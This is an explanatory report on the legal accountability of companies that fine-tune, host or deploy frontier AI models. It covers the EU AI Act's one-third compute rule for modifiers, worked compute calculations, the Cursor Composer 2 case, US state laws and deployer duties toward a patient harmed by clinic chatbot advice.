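# Legal accountability of third parties who fine-tune or deploy frontier AI models

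## Who changes and deploys frontier models, and the kinds of legal accountability

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. One organisation trains it, but many others may then change, host, resell or deploy it, and some of what they do can hurt people. The law of third-party accountability covers what duties these others owe to regulators, when they must pay for harm, and when prosecutors can charge them. Some of the rules are in recent legislation, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The rest come from much older law on careless conduct, defective products and crime, which courts now have to adapt to software built by several unrelated parties.

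Legislators began with the original developer, the organisation that trained the model others build on. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call this a sensible starting point because these companies generally have the resources to reduce risks. But they also describe a gap this leaves. An original developer might train its model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier, meaning anyone other than the original developer who changes the model, could later train it to comply.

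### The chain of actors

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a second stage refines the result. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that are of no use to end users until someone builds a system around them. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The distinction matters because a deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own activity or offers it to others, mostly deals with the system, but the fault may lie in the underlying model.

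Modifiers and intermediaries may come between the original developer and the deployer. Intermediaries, such as model hosts, cloud services and resellers, pass a model on or make it available without necessarily changing it. A host can appear in this chain more than once, storing first the original model and later a changed version. Williams and colleagues add suppliers of data and computing power before the original developer, and app stores just before the user. They also note that one company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and runs a store for applications that use them.

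No party in the chain sees the whole of it. The division usually looks something like this:

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its training data and tests; customers' requests, if the model runs on its own servers | The first training, the safeguards, the licence terms, the manner of release |
| Intermediary | The files it stores, their descriptions, its own customers | Whether the model stays available through its service, and to whom |
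| Modifier | Its own data and tests; whatever the original developer published | The changes it makes and the terms on which it passes the model on |
| Deployer | Its users, the setting, the answers people actually receive | The task, the instructions, any human check on the answers |
| Person affected | The advice or decision, often without knowing which model produced it | Very little |

Williams and colleagues trace two problems to this division. A modifier with partial knowledge of the original model may damage its safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop harmful output or actions) without noticing. The original developer is also unlikely to foresee every change that others will make.

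The chain can also have many more links than five. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over several generations. Each model on the site can carry a "model card", a document on its uses, performance and risks. On average, the parent's card was roughly twice as long as the child's, though length is a crude measure of information and a short card can be accurate. About 30% of the derivative models had cards with wording that suggests they were generated automatically.

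The licence changed in about 15% of some 320,000 parent-child pairs of models, usually from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same agreement, which restricts certain uses. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences without those restrictions. Laufer and colleagues think some of these changes may breach the original terms. Someone who downloads a third-generation model may therefore honestly believe they are free of conditions that the original developer never waived.

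Even a modifier who checks the original model may find little information about how its developer made it. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the same repository.

### Open weights and access through an interface

How much a modifier can do, and how much the original developer can do about it, depends heavily on how the model is released. With open weights, the original developer publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and change the model. (Open source, as the Open Source Initiative defines it, also requires information about the training data.) With closed weights, the parameters stay on servers that the original developer or its partners control. Customers reach the model through a website or an application programming interface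 (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers.

A company that offers its model only through an API can log requests, filter answers and close accounts. It may also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples but never holds the weights. A company that publishes the weights loses nearly all of this control. It can stop distributing the file, but it cannot recall copies that others already hold, and it often will not know who has them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on open-weight models, such as content filters, as trivial to disable.

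Williams and colleagues observe that someone who holds a model's weights may be better placed to find and fix the risks of a change than someone who works through an API, so the API customer may not always be the safer modifier. This could matter in a negligence lawsuit, which often depends on what the defendant was able to check.

Open weights matter for frontier models even though the strongest current models are mostly closed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adopts the estimate that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months, so a model that was at the frontier last winter may now have a freely downloadable equal.

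### Ways of changing a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes its weights and usually uses far less data than the original training. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images, or on past questions from patients with answers that doctors approved. Many of the derivatives on Hugging Face are made by a simpler process, quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware.

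Other changes do not alter the weights. A deployer can give the model tools, such as a web browser, a patient database or the power to send email. It can also write scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan, remember and carry out a task in several steps. The simplest change is a standing instruction, which the deployer writes once and its software places before every conversation ("answer briefly; do not recommend other clinics"). Williams and colleagues count both scaffolding and prompting as modification. Legislators need not agree, and a legal test can easily cover one technique but not another. The European Commission's one-third rule, for instance, is based on the computing power that a modifier spent on training.

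In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can gain some of the teacher's abilities even though nobody has changed the teacher's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. It is not obvious whether the student counts as a modified version of the teacher or as a new model, and the teacher's developer may never learn that the student exists.

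Any of these changes can add capabilities or weaken safeguards, even if the modifier intends neither. A study by Davidson and colleagues, on which Williams and colleagues rely, found that most of the techniques it examined improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and that fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. Other researchers found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken safeguards, both in open models and in models accessed through an API. However, Williams and colleagues concede that verifiable cases of concrete harm from a modifier's change were "surprisingly scarce" in 2025, and suggest that this may be partly because a causal link is difficult to prove. Less harm may also have occurred than the laboratory results would suggest, and the public record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

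### How many modified models there are

Williams and colleagues cited over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang put the total at more than 3 million models, shared by over 18 million users (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

The number of modified frontier models is much lower than 3 million, a count that includes original models, small specialised ones and many that hardly anyone uses. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that about half of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each, and that the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards.

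The derivatives of one capable model family give a better idea. Qwen, the open-weight series from the Chinese company Alibaba, had more than 113,000 derivatives in March 2026, by Hugging Face's count. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by the technology analyst firm Constellation Research, put the figure at 151,448 by August, with 180 to 210 added each day. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Different definitions of a derivative probably explain much of the difference. The March count rises to over 200,000 if it includes every model that its uploader tagged "Qwen". The Qwen family also includes small models, so even the lower figures overstate the number of derivatives near the frontier.

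The people behind these models include researchers, start-ups, large corporations, hobbyists and some malicious actors. Developers with no company or university affiliation accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. According to Hugging Face, individuals and small collectives compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models, and now determine much of what ordinary users can run. The public figures for closed models are older. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

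### Three kinds of accountability

Regulatory duties are obligations that a public authority enforces. They are largely meant to prevent harm, and they apply whether or not anyone has suffered it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, the party that develops the model and markets it under its own name) must give certain users documentation about the model. If the model is in the most capable class, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it and protect it against cyberattack. A party that ignores such duties risks a fine or an order to correct or withdraw the product.

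In a civil liability case, the injured person sues for compensation and keeps what the court awards. She must normally prove that she was injured and that something the defendant did or supplied caused the injury. In a negligence claim she must also prove that the defendant was careless, but many countries apply strict liability to defective products, which removes that requirement.

Criminal liability allows the state to punish. A prosecutor brings the case, the standard of proof is high, and most serious offences require a mental element of intention, knowledge or recklessness. Offences aimed at AI models themselves are new. Williams and colleagues point to one in the United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Bill, which targets models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

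A party can face one kind of accountability without the others. An authority can fine a company for failing to write the documents the AI Act requires, even if the model has injured nobody and no one has a claim for damages. A shop that has met every regulatory duty may still owe a customer damages for carelessly letting a chatbot give her dangerous advice, even if the shop committed no crime. One act can also lead to regulatory, civil and criminal proceedings at once, before different bodies that may reach different views of the facts.

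### An example with five parties

Developer A, a company in the United States, trains a capable model and publishes its weights. Company B, in Singapore, downloads them, fine-tunes the model and sells access to the result. Company C, in Ireland, hosts B's version on its servers. Clinic D, in France, buys access and uses the model to advise its patients. Patient E follows the advice and is injured.

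A has never heard of the clinic and cannot take its weights back. B knows what it added to the model, but it knows only what A chose to publish about the original training. C can cut off the service but may not know that patients depend on it. D is the only one of the four companies that meets E and could have had a doctor check the model's output before it reached her. E knows only what the clinic told her and may not know that a model was involved.

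The cause of the bad advice is unknown. A's model may have had the error from the start. B may have trained it on poor medical data, or weakened a safeguard without noticing. D's standing instructions may have made the model less likely to tell people to see a doctor. The cause affects whom E should sue and which party an authority or a prosecutor would look at first, but four companies in four countries hold the evidence.

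## When changing a model makes someone its legal provider

In the example with five parties, Company B downloads a published model, trains it further on medical data and sells the result. B's duties to regulators under the AI Act depend largely on whether it has become the provider of a new model or is still using A's. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles of an EU law, states that existing models may be fine-tuned "into new models", but no article specifies how large the change must be.

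The current criteria for when changing a model makes someone its provider come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. They matter because only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it has announced that it will base enforcement on its own interpretation. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the enforcement powers followed a year later (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

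### The one-third rule

Under the Commission's approach, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission did not want every fine-tune to create a new provider, so it borrowed an idea from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

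A small company would struggle to measure any of these, so the Commission added an indicative test based on training compute, the computing power spent on training. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The Commission expects a significant change, and treats the modifier as a provider, when

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

The test applies only if the original is a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's indicator is that the model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the category even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

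The modifier must also be independent of the original developer. If the developer keeps training its own model, or pays someone else to do so, the result remains the same model, however much compute is used. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, lists this among the points the Commission made explicit in the final text. It is less clear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API and never holds the weights. The Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The original developer could therefore be responsible for a change its customer designed.

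A provider is someone who places a model on the EU market. Selling access to the model, uploading it for download, and using it internally for a process essential to a service for others all count as doing so. A company that trains a variant for an experiment and then deletes it has not placed it on the market.

### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so the Commission provides substitute thresholds. These apply only if the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

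Each substitute is a third of the minimum compute that usually puts a model in that class. Most models in the class took more than the minimum, so the substitute is nearly always lower than the true threshold would be, and a modifier who does not know the original figure is usually worse off. (The exception is a model that the Commission has placed in a class even though its compute is below the usual minimum.)

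A modifier has no clear right to the original model's compute figure. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the documentation a provider prepares for the authorities covers computational resources. The Commission's list of what a provider must give companies building on the model includes the architecture, the parameters and the type and origin of the training data, but not the compute.

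Some legal commentary still gives a much lower figure, which comes from a spring 2025 draft and is not used in the final text. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes that draft, under which about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP would have been enough to make a modifier the provider. The Commission then raised the general-purpose threshold because several of the models behind the draft figure were academic research projects that it did not think the Act should cover.

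The July 2025 guidelines still appear to be current in October 2026. The EU's first amendment of the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many rules for high-risk systems, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that it left the duties of model providers on their original timetable. The compute thresholds may change, however. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of them among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raises the 10²⁵ figure, the substitute threshold for modifiers of systemic-risk models should rise with it.

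### What a new provider has to do

A modifier who crosses the threshold does not take over all of the original developer's paperwork. The Commission limits most of the ordinary duties to the modification:

| Duty of a model provider | What a modifier owes after becoming one |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, on request | Information about the modification |
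| Documentation for companies that build the model into their systems | Information about the modification |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Covers only the data used in the modification |
| A public summary of the training content | Covers only the data used in the modification |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | The full duty |
| For systemic-risk models: notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | The full duties, with no stated limit |

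Modifiers in the last row have by far the heaviest obligations. If the original model had systemic risk and the modifier crosses the threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and include an estimate of its compute to two significant figures. It can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission treats those as a way to manage the risk, not as grounds for reclassifying the model.

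The Commission would also find it hard to limit these duties to the modification, even if it wanted to. Testing whether a model helps people build weapons means testing the whole model, including the original developer's work, which the modifier may know very little about.

A modifier need not write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights and basic technical information public. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models or to models that make money. Even a model available only on the provider's own website counts as making money, according to the Commission, if the site carries advertising. Company B sells access, so it would not qualify.

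### Three cases with numbers

The Commission accepts any reasonable method of estimating compute, provided the modifier believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For a typical large language model, it offers the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose A's model has 70 billion parameters and A trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original compute is then about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and a third of it is 2.1 × 10²⁴.

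| Case | Data used by the modifier | Modifier's compute (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune | 200 million tokens | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Not a provider |
| Large further training | 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Provider |
| Original compute unknown | 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² | Provider |

The small fine-tune, which is closest to what Company B would do with a collection of medical questions and answers, falls short of the threshold by a factor of 25,000. The 70 billion parameters are the same in both calculations and cancel out, so B can compare only the amounts of data. To cross the threshold, it would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of A's 15 trillion. Few companies outside the AI industry have close to that much text.

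In the case of large further training, the modifier uses 40% as much compute as the original training and becomes a provider, but with only the ordinary duties. The original and additional compute total 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the modifier trained on 10 trillion tokens instead of 6 trillion, the total would be about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model would then be presumed to have systemic risk under the Act, although A's model was not, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from.

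The third modifier starts from the same model, but A has not revealed how much data it trained on, and the modifier cannot estimate it. The modifier has used less than 1% of the original compute but still becomes a provider, because the substitute threshold for this model corresponds to only about 79 billion tokens. Under the Commission's other formula, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, 64 Nvidia H100 chips would reach that threshold in about 12 days at the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes. If A published the amount of training data, the modifier would not have a provider's duties.

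### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The Commission thought in 2025 that few modifications would meet its test and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. A plausible example appeared within eight months, when Cursor, an American company that makes AI tools for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users noticed traces of Kimi, a model family from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest.

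Cursor claims that its training accounts for about 75% of the total compute. If so, it used about three times as much compute as was used to train the original model, or nine times the Commission's threshold of one third. Such figures are easy to misread because companies tend to report their share of the total, while the Commission's test uses a share of the original. One third of the original compute equals one quarter of the combined total, so Cursor would have exceeded the threshold with a 26% share.

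One weakness of the claim is that it comes from the company, which was then under pressure to show that its model was more than a rebranded Kimi. The wording also varies between reports. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Robinson described a quarter of the "pretraining", the first and usually largest stage of training, rather than a quarter of all compute. If that version is right, Cursor's share of the pretraining alone would still be well above the threshold.

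It is also unclear what counts as training compute. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, generating the attempts can use much of the compute. A strict reading of the Commission's rule might exclude some of that. But Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if almost nine-tenths of the compute Cursor claims were excluded, which seems unlikely.

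Composer 2.5, the successor, exceeds the threshold by a wider margin. Cursor says the model is built on the same version of Kimi K2.5 and that 85% of its total compute went into additional training. That additional training used almost six times the compute of the base model, or about 17 times the threshold.

On these figures, Cursor would be the provider of both models under the guidelines, assuming it offers them in the EU. Whether it would also have the systemic-risk duties depends on the absolute amount of training compute. If the base accounts for a quarter of the total, Composer 2 passes 10²⁵ FLOP when the base took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives the model 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Using the active parameters in the Commission's formula, Moonshot would have needed about 13 trillion tokens to reach 2.5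 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, the earlier model from which it developed K2.5. Composer 2 is therefore probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, though this is a rough estimate from partial figures and not a finding by any authority.

Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Whoever develops a model and markets it under its own name is the provider from the start, so no one will need to compare this model with an earlier one.

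### Californian and New York law

Two American states count fine-tuning compute differently, and their laws cover far fewer of those who modify models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to foundation models (in essence, general-purpose models) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies".

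Despite that phrase, the law's definitions of a frontier model and a "frontier developer", read together, cover a company that modifies a model only if its own training reaches 10²⁶, even when the original developer's compute already takes the total over that threshold. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Most of the law's duties then apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. On the rough figures above, Cursor's own training for Composer 2 was well short of 10²⁶, so the company would fall outside the Californian definition while probably meeting the European one.

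California's test can be stricter than the EU's. Its threshold is fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP, while the EU's is a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the EU threshold is the higher of the two, and a modifier could become a frontier developer in California before it became a provider in the EU.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. It would have applied to developers who copied abilities from a stronger model, even if their own models were nowhere near the size of a frontier model. The legislature later amended the Act to follow California's approach more closely, so an ordinary fine-tuner of another company's model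 should be outside it for much the same reason. Neither state adopted a separate, lower threshold for fine-tuning like the one in SB 1047, the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

### Does compute measure the right thing?

The obvious objection to the one-third rule is that a small amount of compute can change a model a great deal. The usual evidence is still a three-year-old study in which Davidson and colleagues rated techniques for improving a trained model by the extra training compute needed for the same gain. By their figures, a modifier could match the gain from a fivefold increase in training compute while using less than a thirtieth of the compute set by the Commission's threshold.

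Some of those techniques, such as better prompts and tools, involve no training, so they count as zero under the one-third rule. The objection is strongest for safeguards. A modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing any of three properties, one of which is systemic risk. Training a model to stop refusing requests can raise that risk without making the model more capable, and it takes few examples. A modifier who removed the refusals from a dangerous model would therefore meet the Commission's general standard but fall far short of its numerical test.

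Distillation raises a related problem. The Commission's instructions for estimating cumulative compute let the developer of a student model leave out the large amount of compute used to train the teacher model, even though the student's new abilities came from the teacher. The developer may still have to count the compute used to generate private training data.

Composer 2 provides newer but inconclusive evidence. The Decoder reports that it scored 61.3 on Cursor's coding benchmark, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5. This fits the Commission's expectation that a very large modification will produce a significant change. But the benchmark is internal, and the comparison is with Cursor's previous model rather than an unmodified Kimi K2.5, so it does not isolate the effect of the extra training. It also does not cover modifications below the threshold, where Davidson and colleagues found the cheap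 gains.

The relative threshold also produces odd results. A modifier could add 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ without becoming a provider, because this is only 30% of the original compute. Another company that trained a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of what the modifier used, would face the full systemic-risk duties. The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model, so a fixed number would penalise people who modify large models. That is fair to modifiers, but it means that those who change the most powerful models can use the most compute before they become providers.

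The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends it mostly on practical grounds. A company can estimate its compute before training begins, using records it already keeps and without a team of evaluators. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* likewise called the 10²³ threshold fairly easy for companies to check. A test based on capabilities would have to specify which benchmarks count, who runs them and how large a gain is significant, and a hobbyist would have to pay for the tests to be sure of the answer.

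Another argument supports the Commission's approach. The Commission justifies the systemic-risk duties of large modifiers on the ground that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such big changes will affect the risk. This suggests that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. It is well known in the field that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so a developer who publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model can reasonably be expected to plan for it. On that view, compute is needed only to separate unforeseeable modifications from predictable ones. But the argument works only if original developers bear the risk of predictable changes, and it does not extend to models outside the systemic-risk class, whose developers have no duty to assess such risks.

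The one-third rule also provides less certainty than promised. It is only "indicative", and the European Commission insists on case-by-case assessment, so staying below the threshold does not guarantee that a modifier will avoid becoming a provider. The Commission sounds firmer in its published answers, where it states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company could reasonably rely on that statement in planning, but the Court of Justice would not have to agree. It might decide that a small, deliberate removal of safeguards changed the systemic risk significantly, regardless of the compute used.

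The Commission's rule is probably a good one for ordinary modifiers, who add a product catalogue or a house style. Most such changes are harmless, and there are far too many for a regulator to read documents about each. The rule is much weaker for the rare small modification that makes a capable model dangerous.

### Changes below the threshold

Company B's small fine-tune used far less than a third of the compute used to train A's model, so B is not a provider. B's model may still behave quite differently from A's. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for keeping such a model compliant. If nobody updates the documentation, a clinic that buys B's version may receive documentation that describes only A's original model.

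Orrick tentatively reads the Act as keeping the original provider responsible, even for changes it did not make. This reading has some support, since the Act's duties continue throughout a model's life and the official forms for model documentation and training summaries call for information about modified versions. But the European Commission defines a model's lifecycle by the development that the provider carries out or commissions, and adds that different considerations apply when someone else modifies the model, so it is difficult to treat B's fine-tune as a stage in the life of A's model. It is at least as plausible that the model rules make nobody responsible for B's changes.

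Even if Orrick is right, A could not do the job without B's help. The Act does not require a modifier to report its changes to the original provider, so A may not know that B exists, let alone what data B used.

Orrick, drawing on the Blue Guide, suggests one exception under which a modifier may become the provider if it markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. Cursor did that with Composer 2. Applied generally, this exception would make the one-third test largely irrelevant, because people usually publish a fine-tuned model under a name of their own, and the Commission did not mean to turn most of them into providers. A cautious company might still avoid rebranding a model it has barely changed, because the definition of a provider refers to marketing under one's own name.

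The Commission has not explained whether it would add together several small modifications by the same company. If B makes four in a year, each using 10% of the original compute, the total is 40%. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. The problem is harder when the changes come from different companies. B could use 30% and pass the model to another company that uses 30% more. Together they would have used 60%, but neither would have crossed the threshold by itself, and the second might not know how much the first had used.

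The same can happen at the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose training the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴. The combined compute passes 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, although the original model did not reach it. But the modifier has used only 22% of the original compute, so on the numerical test it is not a provider and has no duty to notify the Commission.

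Orrick proposes handling this by contract. A provider can require its customers to report modifications promptly, supply the necessary documents and submit to audits. It can also forbid some kinds of fine-tuning and demand reimbursement if a customer's breach leads to a fine. The contract can state that a customer who releases the model under its own name becomes the provider, but a private agreement about a public duty would not bind the Commission.

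These terms suit a company that licenses its model to known customers who have signed a contract and have money to lose. They work poorly for open weights, because the original developer has no negotiated contract with the people who download its files. If the developer restricts modification in the licence, it may also lose the open-source exemption, which requires that anyone be free to use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission does allow proportionate terms aimed at serious risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but Orrick notes that nobody has defined which terms would qualify. A duty to report every fine-tune to the original developer would be difficult to justify as that kind of safety restriction.

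The gap concerns only the duties attached to models. B may still become the provider of a high-risk AI system under separate provisions of the Act, which do not depend on the amount of training compute. The Commission also states that its guidelines do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability, so B cannot defend against an injured patient's claim by showing that it used less than a third of the original compute.

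## Duties of companies that deploy a model without changing it

Clinic D bought access to Company B's version of the model and made it available to patients. Because D has not trained any model, the one-third rule cannot make it the provider of one. But the AI Act regulates systems separately from models, and D uses a system built around B's model. The duties attached to that system depend mainly on its purpose, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

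The strictest rules are for high-risk systems, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* divides into two groups. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Software that gives patients individual medical advice would probably be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would put it in the Annex I group. A chatbot that only books appointments would not be a medical device. Annex III also includes emergency triage of patients, so one clinic could have systems in both groups.

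The Act defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. According to the Commission's transparency guidelines, published in November 2026, a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, but does not need technical control of it. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) cites the guidelines' example of a company that is not a deployer because it commissions an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. D is a deployer because it chose the system and decided that patients would use it.

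### What an ordinary deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of those who deploy high-risk systems, none of which binds D yet. Once they apply, D must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system. If D has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, D must stop using it and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the national authority. After a serious incident, which patient E's injury may well be, D must immediately inform the provider first and then the authorities.

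D must ensure that input data is relevant and representative, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only to the extent that it controls the data and the logs. If the logs are on B's servers, D may have nothing to keep. Six months is also short for medical harm. A patient who discovers her injury after a year may find that the clinic has lawfully deleted the logs of the system's answers to her, unless another law, such as one on medical records, required it to keep them longer.

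Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their own staff when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. It does not require a doctor to read every answer, but D has to arrange a doctor's review if B's instructions call for one. If the instructions call only for weekly checks on a sample of answers, D could let the system advise patients alone and still comply, although a court hearing a compensation claim might think that careless.

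Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell the people concerned. This second duty does not cover Annex I systems, so Article 26 would not oblige D to tell E that her advice came from a chatbot classed as a medical device.

Monitoring is harder when a deployer connects several systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes a hospital that uses AI from four vendors. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how sensitive the ward alarms should be. The vendor of the scoring system then recalibrates its model, as its approved plan allows. The alarms may now work less well, although nobody has changed them and no single system has been substantially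 modified. CERRE leaves open who is responsible. The hospital connected the systems and may be the only party able to notice the problem, but its duty to monitor is based on each vendor's separate instructions.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The transparency rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk and have been in force since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 50* divides them between provider and deployer. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must also mark the output in a machine-detectable form. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public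 interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

If B built the chat system, B has to make sure that patients know they are talking to a machine. D may not have to notify E separately under Article 50, because a private answer to one patient is hardly text published to inform the public. But an unreviewed AI-written page about vaccines on D's website would probably need a label. D could not use B's machine-readable mark as that label, because readers cannot see it.

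The notice may be unnecessary if a doctor reads the system's suggestion and then advises the patient herself. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists exceptions to the chatbot rule, including tools that only assist a human who delivers the final response. The maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

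### How clinic D can become a provider

A deployer can also be a provider. If D bought only access to B's model and had its own programmers build the patient chat, D would be the system's provider from the start, because it would have developed the system and put it into service under its own name.

Suppose instead that B sells a finished system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. D can do all three without changing the model's weights.

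The simplest way for a deployer to become a provider is to put its own name on the system. If B's product is already a high-risk medical device and D presents it to patients as its own "Clinic D Assistant", D becomes the provider even if it has changed only the logo. Article 25 lets a contract allocate the obligations differently, so B could agree to keep them. It is less clear whether an authority could still pursue D if B then failed to meet them. Rebranding a system that is not high-risk does not make D its provider.

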